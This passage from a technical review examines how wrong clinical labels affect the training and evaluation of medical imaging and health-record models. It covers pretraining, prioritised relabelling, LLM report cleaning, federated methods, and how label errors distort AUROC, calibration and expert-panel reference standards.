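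The team then modified DISC and DivideMix. They added the reversed term from SCE, softened the labels during warm-up, and set a separate confidence threshold for each class to make rare classes easier to keep. The printed formula gives the rarest class the threshold meant for the most common one, which is presumably a mistake. On the three real datasets, the modified DISC averaged 56.1% at the chosen epoch, compared with 43.9% for the original DISC and 53.6% for ordinary training. The team describes the improvement as marginal. They made these changes in response to failures on the same datasets, so the advantage may shrink on new ones.

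### Pretraining without labels

Self-supervised pretraining teaches a network from the images alone before it sees any diagnoses, so wrong labels can't affect this stage. Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, compared eight kinds of pretraining on five sets of medical images, each followed by Co-teaching or DivideMix. Contrastive pretraining worked best with both methods. It teaches a network to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly and different images differently. Pretraining that taught the network to reconstruct or generate images did worse than no pretraining.

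When more than half of the labels in a set of chest X-rays were flipped at random, Co-teaching without pretraining never predicted some of the classes. Pretraining eliminated this problem. Pretraining on everyday photographs also worked well. It worked better than pretraining on the medical images themselves for photographs of skin conditions, but worse for fetal ultrasound, which looks nothing like a photograph.

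The gain was much smaller when the errors swapped similar diagnoses, such as COVID-19 and other lung infections. Good image features help a network detect a label that differs from those of similar images, but they can't help if most of those images have the same wrong label. Clinicians' errors are closer to this second case. The team tested only error rates of 30% and above, so the results don't show what pretraining adds at 10% or 20%.

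*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) compared a network trained from scratch with a pretrained one on everyday photographs, with 30% of the 5,000 training labels wrong. The network trained from scratch scored 64.1%, compared with 73.6% on clean labels. The pretrained network scored 78.7%, compared with 80.7% on clean labels. Pretraining reduced the drop caused by wrong labels from 9.5 points to 2.0, and it also improved the score on clean labels.

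The same logic applies to large pretrained models that link medical images with text. A hospital can adapt one by prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only a short set of numbers that stands in for the written description of each disease. *Geometry-Aware Distillation for Prompt Tuning Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests its method with 16 training cases per class, some or all with flipped labels. The method kept more accuracy than an earlier one, especially with 12 or 16 flips per class. If all 16 labels are wrong, any remaining accuracy must come from the pretrained model, so the result is better evidence for the value of pretraining than for learning from wrong labels. The flips were also random, although the paper presents them as a stand-in for clinicians' disagreement.

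### Relabelling on a budget

The alternative to working around wrong labels is to fix some of them. Bernhardt and colleagues start by training a network on the noisy labels and then give each case a priority score:

priority = cross-entropy between label and prediction − entropy of the prediction

Each case is scored by the cross-entropy between its label and the network's prediction, minus the entropy of the prediction. The cross-entropy is high when the network disagrees with the label. The entropy is high when the network is unsure, so subtracting it moves ambiguous cases down the list. Clinicians relabel the highest-scoring cases first, adding new readings to each until one label has a majority. An ambiguous case may need many readings, so correcting clear mistakes first fixes more labels on the same budget.

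| Recorded label | Network's chance of pneumonia | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumonia | 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| No pneumonia | 60% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Pneumonia | 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

They simulated this on 26,684 NIH chest X-rays that radiologists had re-read for signs of pneumonia. Judged against the radiologists' readings, 12.6% of the labels derived from the original NIH ones were wrong. These labels missed 34% of the films with such signs and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Ranking the films with an ordinary network raised the share of correct labels from 87.4% to 90%, a gain of about 700 films, with a third of the readings that random selection needed. Subtracting the entropy made little difference on X-rays, so the team left it out of this simulation.

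On the photographs, relabelling about a third of the training set raised the accuracy of the network trained from scratch from 64.1% to as much as 70.9%, and that of the pretrained network from 78.7% to 80.3%. A robust training method without relabelling brought the network trained from scratch to 67.0%. Pretraining alone therefore improved accuracy more than relabelling alone, and the two together came close to the result with clean labels.

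Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation labels before the training labels. In one test with 40% image-dependent label errors, a pretrained network scored slightly higher than Co-teaching on the noisy validation set, although Co-teaching was actually 4 points better. Relabelling 10% of the validation images made the two scores level, and relabelling 20% put Co-teaching ahead.

This kind of ranking can't find mistakes that the network has learned to make. The network trained on the German dermatologists' labels repeated 65% of their mistakes on new images, so most of the images they had mislabelled would have had a low priority score. Confident learning, a widely used way of finding wrong labels, estimates how often each diagnosis is mislabelled as each of the others, then flags cases whose predictions pass a threshold for another class. According to *Adaptive Label Error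 Detection* (2026), this method flags few correct labels but misses many wrong ones.

### Checking labels against the clinicians' text

If the label came from a report, a language model can re-read the report. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 chest CT reports from a large public dataset for 18 findings. Its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time and differed in about 16,000 cases. About a third of the differences concerned lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), for which the kappa was only 0.31.

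Radiologists then read a sample of the reports on which the labels differed. They agreed with GPT-5.4 on 91 of 99 lymphadenopathy labels and on 72 of 97 other labels. Some of the existing lymphadenopathy labels were apparently based on any mention of small lymph nodes, which is as much a difference in labelling convention as a mistake.

The overall gain was small. On 100 randomly chosen reports, the existing labels had an average F1 of 93.8% against the radiologists, GPT-5.4 had 95.1%, and a majority vote of three language models had 96.0%. The method is therefore most useful for identifying the one or two findings whose labels are badly wrong. The radiologists judged only the text, so any misreading of the scan in the original report would remain in the cleaned labels. The team also didn't train a diagnostic model on the new labels.

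Sometimes the dataset already contains the right label. ODIR-5K, which has photographs of both eyes, gives each patient one set of diagnoses, so a healthy eye can be given the label of the diseased one. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) takes each eye's diagnosis from the clinicians' keywords instead of using a robust loss to infer which eye is diseased. Using such text is the better choice where it exists, and developers should look for it before trying any of the training methods.

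### Unpredictable errors for individual patients

A method can restore a model's average accuracy without showing which patients the model gets wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues call this a lottery of mistakes. They count a prediction as regretful when it matches the recorded label but is wrong, or differs from the label but is right. On the mortality dataset with 40% of positive labels deleted, 19.5% of predictions were regretful both with and without the corrected loss.

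This result follows from the definition of regret. With only two possible answers, checking a prediction against the recorded label and checking it against the truth give different results exactly when the label is wrong. Regret therefore equals the share of wrong labels whatever the model predicts, so no training method could have lowered it. The corrected loss did change the kind of regret. The share of patients with a wrong prediction that looked right fell from 17.3% to 5.8%, and the share with a correct prediction that looked wrong rose by the same amount.

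If clinicians miss even 5% of positive cases, any patient recorded as negative might be a missed case. This put the labels of more than half the patients in the five datasets in doubt.

Nagaraj and colleagues suggest estimating the doubt for each patient. At hospital A, the cautious clinicians' 18 false alarms are about 20% of their positive labels, and their 30 misses are about 3% of their negative labels. A developer could flip those shares of the positive and negative labels at random, train a model on the result, and repeat this many times. Each set of flipped labels is a plausible guess at the truth, and a patient is doubtful if the predictions for that patient often contradict these guesses.

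The team tested this on intensive-care records from MIMIC with 40% of positive labels deleted. Dropping the 20% most doubtful training patients lowered the error on new patients by 14.9% compared with a baseline that used the model's own confidence. In a test with 20% of positive labels deleted, the model made no prediction for the 40% most doubtful new patients, and its error on the rest was 6.6% lower than with ordinary confidence scores. The method needs the flip table, so at a real hospital the quality of its doubt estimates depends on how accurately the error rates are estimated.

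### Tests across several hospitals

No study appears to have used these methods to train a model on clinicians' wrong labels and then tested it at a hospital that supplied no training data. Tests across several hospitals mostly use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and a central server repeatedly averages the copies. The scans stay at each hospital, so nobody can inspect all the labels together.

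Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, compared four methods with plain averaging on six datasets. The task was to outline structures such as lung nodules or prostate cancer. In five datasets, the noisy labels were one reader's outline and the clean ones a consensus of several readers. In the sixth, software had drawn the noisy outlines and experts the clean ones. The team divided each dataset among three to five "hospitals", by scanner, centre or reader in some datasets and at random in others. The score is Dice, which measures the overlap between two outlines from 0 (none) to 100 (identical). The averages over the six datasets are:

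| Method | All labels clean | Half of each hospital's labels noisy | Some hospitals entirely noisy | All labels noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.6 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| FedSelect (selects cases and hospitals) | 72.1 | 70.7 | 68.6 | 67.1 |
| FedCorr (corrects labels) | 66.9 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| IOP-FL (adapts the model to each hospital) | 71.3 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 66.8 |

Noisy labels lowered the score of plain averaging by almost 5 points, and the best method recovered about 1 point of that. FedSelect was ahead by about as much when every label was clean, so its advantage probably has little to do with handling wrong labels. Only some of the gains over plain averaging were statistically significant, mainly IOP-FL's on Dice and FedSelect's on finding the right number of structures. FedCorr did best on the prostate slides, where pathologists disagreed most, but it was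 also ahead there with clean labels.

Noisy labels seem to do more harm when a few hospitals have all of them. Plain averaging lost 1 point when half of the labels at every hospital were noisy and 3 points when some hospitals had only noisy labels. The comparison is rough because the share of noisy labels in the second case ranged from 29% to 74% across datasets. All the test cases came from the training hospitals, so the benchmark doesn't show how any method would do at a new one.

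Correcting labels centrally can also erase real differences between hospitals. In *Improving Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Across Clinical Sites*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to outline brain lesions on MRI scans from several sites. Their method changes a label only if the model predicts a different one with confidence above a threshold, which is set separately for lesion and normal tissue. The shared central model makes the corrections, because each hospital's own copy gradually fits that hospital's errors. The researchers report accuracy comparable to that of a model trained on pooled data with clean labels.

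This works well if the hospitals' differences are mistakes. But if one hospital deliberately includes the faint rim of each lesion in its outlines and the others don't, the central model would remove the rim as an error. The final model's outlines would then differ from those drawn by that hospital's own readers on nearly every lesion.

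## How can a model be judged when the new hospital's labels are disputed too?

A hospital that tests a model before using it scores the model against its own clinicians' labels, some of which are wrong. Suppose one reader labels each film at hospital B, and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. If 10% of B's patients have pneumonia, a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 will score only about 0.70. Wrong labels can also raise a score. If B's readers and the model miss pneumonia in the same patients, the model's misses count as correct.

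### Random errors lower the score

Measured AUROC is the chance that a film labelled "pneumonia" gets a higher score than a film labelled "no pneumonia". Let *a* be the share of the "pneumonia" labels that are wrong, *b* the share of the "no pneumonia" labels that are wrong, and *A* the true AUROC. In a random pair of films, one with each label, both labels can be right, both can be wrong, or only one can be wrong.

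| The two films in truth | How often | Chance that the film labelled "pneumonia" scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| Both labels are wrong | *ab* | 1 − *A* |
| Both films show pneumonia, or neither does | *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) | 0.5 |

Multiplying across the rows and adding up gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5).

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* contains this formula, and Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove it in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* by counting pairs in the same way.

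The shares *a* and *b* differ from the flip rate. As at hospital A, flipping 10% of labels at 10% prevalence makes half of the "pneumonia" labels wrong, so *a* is 0.5. Of every 1,000 films, 820 are labeled "no pneumonia" and 10 of those are missed cases, so *b* is 0.012. The measured AUROC is then 0.5 + 0.488 × 0.4 = 0.695. The table repeats the calculation for other prevalences and for a majority vote of three readers who err independently, which is wrong 2.8% of the time.

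| Prevalence | Wrong share of "pneumonia" labels, one reader | Measured AUROC, one reader | Measured AUROC, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 2% | 84% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

A model can therefore seem to fail after a move even if neither it nor the readers have got worse. If it moves from a clinic where half the patients have pneumonia to one where 2% do, its score falls from 0.82 to 0.56 because there are many more false alarms for each real case.

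On average, random label errors don't change which of two models scores higher, but they narrow the gap. At hospital B, true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 become 0.70 and 0.67. The gap is half as wide, so telling the models apart takes roughly four times as many patients.

### Shared mistakes raise it

The formula assumes that the wrong labels are unrelated to the model's scores. Suppose that 60 of B's 100 pneumonias are obvious and 40 are faint, and that the model ranks the obvious films above all others but can't tell faint ones from healthy ones. Its true AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If B's readers also miss the 40 faint cases, only the obvious films are labeled "pneumonia" and the measured AUROC is 1.00. If the readers had instead missed 40 pneumonias at random, it would have been 0.79.

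*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states that an imperfect reference can raise or lower a test's measured sensitivity and specificity, depending on whether the reference and the test err on the same patients. The German network trained on dermatologists' labels is an example of inflation, since it scored about 11 points higher against their labels than against biopsy.

The gap is larger in dentistry. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of models that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 34 of them, the reference was either a reading of the same image given to the model or could not be determined. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when measured against readings of the same image, and 47.9% against blinded readings of cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional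 scan.

Shared blind spots could explain most of that. In a series of 1,508 teeth, ordinary close-up radiographs showed 55% of the lesions visible on cone-beam CT. A model that reproduced 92.3% of the readers' findings and found nothing else would detect about 51% of those lesions. Alkhattab and Bokhary caution that same-image studies can't show which way the bias runs for a real model, because that depends on whether the model errs on the same teeth as the readers.

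Other measures have the same weakness. In simulations reported in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023), a classifier with the skill of a coin toss could get a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient when the reference labels were imperfect. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI models, adds a concern about fairness. If clinicians underdiagnose a disease in one group of patients, a model that correctly finds it in that group will look less accurate than one that repeats the underdiagnosis.

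### Gestational diabetes in Dublin

Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning*, measured separately how real recording errors affect training and testing. They compared 37,651 pregnancy records from a Dublin maternity hospital with a database in which the diabetes team entered each case after a laboratory had confirmed it. The records lacked 564 of the team's 3,952 cases of gestational diabetes (14.3%). Of the 4,159 cases in the records, 771 (18.5%) were not in the team's database. The two sources still agreed on 96.5% of pregnancies because most women didn't have the disease, and the kappa was 0.82.

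The team then trained logistic regression to predict the diagnosis from information available at about the twelfth week of pregnancy.

| Training labels | Test labels | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Validated | 0.817 | 0.451 |
| Validated | Validated | 0.817 | 0.450 |
| Validated | Records | 0.814 | 0.395 |

Cleaning the training labels made almost no difference, and three other kinds of model gave the same result. Cleaning the test labels raised average precision, a common way of calculating AUPRC, from 0.395 to 0.450. A hospital that tested the model against its raw records would underestimate its average precision by about an eighth.

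"Validated" here means only that the two databases agreed about a pregnancy. The team removed women whose labels were disputed instead of correcting the labels, so part of the gain in average precision may come from an easier set of patients.

The AUROC also barely moved, which random errors can't explain. With 2020 excluded, about 16% of recorded cases were unconfirmed and about 2% of the women recorded as healthy were missed cases. If these errors were random, the formula would predict a measured AUROC of 0.76, well below 0.814. The women with unconfirmed diagnoses probably scored about as high as the confirmed cases. Some may have had gestational diabetes that the diabetes team failed to enter, or risk factors that made a mistaken entry more likely.

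A hospital's reference standard can change from one year to the next. The team excluded 2020 because the pandemic disrupted testing. For part of that year, the hospital replaced the usual two-hour glucose test with shorter ones, and the share of unconfirmed diagnoses rose to 30%. The diabetes team's database recorded cases confirmed by the two-hour test, so some of the unconfirmed diagnoses may reflect the change of test rather than a mistake.

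Germaine and colleagues also added errors deliberately, relabeling up to 90% of cases as non-cases and up to 90% of non-cases as cases. They trained 100 models on different combinations of these errors and tested them on clean labels, then tested a model trained on clean labels against test sets with the same errors. Noisy training labels lowered both measures gradually. In both training and testing, labeling non-cases as cases did more harm than labeling cases as non-cases.

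The class balance explains why. Of 1,000 women in the validated data, about 117 had the disease. Mislabeling 10% of the healthy women as cases adds 88 false cases to the 117 real ones, and by the formula a true AUROC of 0.817 would then be measured as 0.68. Mislabeling 10% of the cases as healthy hides only 12 of them, and the measured AUROC would be 0.813.

Average precision first fell as false cases entered the test set, then rose again. With 90% of the healthy women relabelled as cases, about 91% of the test set is positive, so random guessing would have an average precision of about 0.91. A hospital that saw only this score might think the model performed excellently, even though the labels are nearly useless.

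The team looked for data from other hospitals to test the model on and could not get any.

### "Gold" labels that depend on the panel

A panel of experts doesn't guarantee a stable reference. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019) contains eight radiologists' readings of the test films from Stanford's public collection. The "gold" label for each film is the majority vote of five radiologists drawn at random from the eight.

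In *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, Abdalla and Fine (2023) drew other panels from the same eight radiologists and measured how well the panels' gold labels agreed. Agreement was above 90% for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and for support devices such as tubes, but low for pneumonia and consolidation, where the label often depended on which radiologists were on the panel.

Eight radiologists can form 56 different panels of five. How many of these would label a film "pneumonia" depends on how the eight split.

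| Radiologists of the eight who see pneumonia | Panels that label the film "pneumonia" |
|---|---|
| 6 or more | 56 of 56 |
| 5 | 46 of 56 |
| 4 | 28 of 56 |
| 3 | 10 of 56 |
| 2 or fewer | 0 of 56 |

Only near-even splits make the label unstable, and those are common for pneumonia. The comparison probably understates the problem, because any two panels of five drawn from eight people share at least two members, while panels from two different hospitals would share none. But the radiologists read the films without clinical information, which may have made them disagree more than they would in practice.

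### How much can 200 adjudicated cases show?

The most direct way to judge the model is on a local test set labelled by several readers who discuss their disagreements. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared individual readers, majority votes and panel discussion on 1,100 chest X-rays, each read by six radiologists, and argue for combining several opinions. Few hospitals could arrange that many readings, so a set of 200 cases is more realistic.

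The usual formula for the variance of an AUROC of *A*, measured on *P* patients with the disease and *N* without it, is

[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*P* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*N* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / *PN*,

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). If 20 of the 200 patients have pneumonia and the model scores 0.85, the variance is 0.0030 and the standard error is its square root, 0.055.

| Pneumonia cases among the 200 | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.85 | 95% interval for a sensitivity of 80% |
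|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 71% to 87% |
| 20 | 0.74 to 0.96 | 58% to 92% |

With 20 pneumonias, the test could detect a collapse in performance but could not distinguish a model that had kept its AUROC of 0.90 from one that had dropped to 0.80. Narrowing the confidence interval to plus or minus 0.05 at 10% prevalence takes about 930 cases. These intervals reflect only chance variation in which patients were sampled, not any labeling mistakes that remain after the panel's discussion.

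A hospital can get more pneumonias into the sample by drawing 100 films that its records label "pneumonia" and 100 that they don't. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, about 51 of the 200 would be real cases. The hospital has to weight the results, because each film from the "no pneumonia" group represents about 8 patients in every 1,000 and each film from the other group about 2. A pneumonia that the records missed therefore counts as much as four or five recorded ones, so the estimate of sensitivity varies a lot between samples. Drawing only from the recorded pneumonias would be worse, since the missed cases could never appear.

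The hospital can also test the model on thousands of ordinary records and correct the score for the labels' known error rates. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives formulas for correcting sensitivity and specificity. For AUROC, the hospital can solve the formula above for the true value. But suppose it estimates *a* by adjudicating 100 recorded pneumonias and finds 50 wrong. That estimate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so a measured AUROC of 0.695 could correspond to a true AUROC anywhere from 0.83 to 1.00. The correction also fails if the readers and the model share mistakes. In the example with 40 faint pneumonias, it would raise a score that is already 1.00.

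### Scoring against each reader

A hospital should also compare the model with individual readers, so that it can tell a poor model from a hard task. This comparison favors the readers if their own votes help decide the labels. Suppose that three readers and a model are each wrong on a random 20% of films. Each reader agrees with the readers' majority vote on 84% of films, while the model agrees with it on only 74%, even though the model is just as accurate.

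The solution is to leave each reader out in turn and score both that reader and the model against the others. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this design with three dermatologists per case. It began with 318 cases that all three had found good enough to grade, but could use only 78 because the public dataset made it hard to work out which dermatologist had given which diagnoses. Those 78 were more disputed than the other 240, so scores on them don't represent ordinary cases. A hospital that builds its own test set can avoid this by storing each reader's labels separately.

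In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues also evaluate models when experts disagree about the truth, but their method handles only yes-or-no questions.

### Scoring with an uncertain reference

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single correct label with a range of plausible ones for tasks with many possible diagnoses. It uses photographs of 419 skin conditions, for which several dermatologists each listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood.

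The older method gives a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, half a point for each second place and so on, and treats the diagnosis with the most points as the truth. Suppose one dermatologist lists only melanoma, another lists melanoma and then a mole, and a third lists a mole and then melanoma. Melanoma gets 2.5 points and the mole gets 1.5, or 62.5% and 37.5% of the total, so the older method counts a model that answers "mole" as wrong.

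Stutz and colleagues treat those percentages as an estimate. In one version of their method, a computer draws many alternative sets of percentages around that estimate, and the sets vary less the more the tester trusts the dermatologists. The model's score is the share of draws in which its answer includes the diagnosis with the highest percentage. With a trust setting of 8, melanoma leads in 77% of draws, so "melanoma" scores 0.77 and "mole" scores 0.23. At 16, the scores are 0.85 and 0.15. With unlimited trust, they are 1 and 0, as under the older method.

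The leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain for at least a quarter of the photographs, and the older method typically overestimated the models' accuracy. At a medium trust setting, a model's accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. When a model's top two or three diagnoses were compared with the most plausible two or three, scores dropped sharply and the models' ranking changed. Sorting the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear, so even accuracy on high-risk cases is not well defined in these data.

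The method has a free setting that nobody knows how to choose, so the team reports results across a range of values. It also assumes that the dermatologists err independently, so an error they all share will appear in every draw.

### Reporting disputed cases separately

Two dermatologists who reviewed the most uncertain cases with Stutz's team attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to mistakes. When a case lacks information or its images are inconclusive, a low score is weak evidence of a poor model. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference labels are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random.

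If, for example, 70% of radiologists see pneumonia on a film, a vote of three radiologists will label it "pneumonia" 78% of the time, so no answer can match the vote more often than that. Another radiologist from the same population would match it only 61% of the time. On a film that divides radiologists evenly, any answer has a 50% chance of matching the vote.

Averaging these films with clear ones can hide an important difference. Suppose that 20% of the films in a test set are disputed.

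| | Clear films | Disputed films | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 97% | 55% | 88.6% |
| Model 2 | 92% | 75% | 88.6% |

Model 1 makes far fewer mistakes where the truth is known. Model 2 may have learned this panel's habits, which would help only at a hospital whose readers share them. The hospital should decide which films count as disputed from the readers' labels alone, before anyone sees the models' predictions. It should still report results on the disputed films, because leaving them out makes any model look better than it will be in use.

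### Checking calibration locally

Wrong labels make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If 10% of hospital B's labels are wrong at random, recalibrating the model on them would raise a correct 5% prediction to 14%. Hospital B should use the adjudicated cases instead, although 200 of them allow only a rough check. If 20 of the 200 have pneumonia, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 15%. If the model's average predicted risk is 13%, it could be right, or it could be almost a third too high if the true rate is 10%.

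Some miscalibration is unrelated to labels. In the Dublin study, logistic regression had a calibration slope of 0.98 when trained on the recorded labels and 0.96 when trained on the validated ones, while a random forest had slopes of 0.55 and 0.64.

Majority votes also distort calibration on disputed cases. Some models give a list of diagnoses meant to include the right one in a chosen share of cases. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz and colleagues, 2023), lists calibrated on majority votes to cover 72% of cases fell short by 10% on average when checked against the experts' own opinions. Calibrating on several labels per case, drawn in proportion to those opinions, removed the shortfall.

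### What reports should say about the reference

According to *TRIAGE*, the STARD-AI reporting guideline for studies of AI diagnostic accuracy requires authors to describe the reference standard openly. The *TRIAGE* framework goes further, calling on evaluators to document whether labels came from consensus, adjudication, pathology or follow-up, and to justify the choice for the intended use. It also recommends measuring agreement between readers and repeating the analysis under other labelling assumptions. Abdalla and Fine want developers to report measures of label noise, justify their list of diagnoses, and use soft labels where they suit the task.
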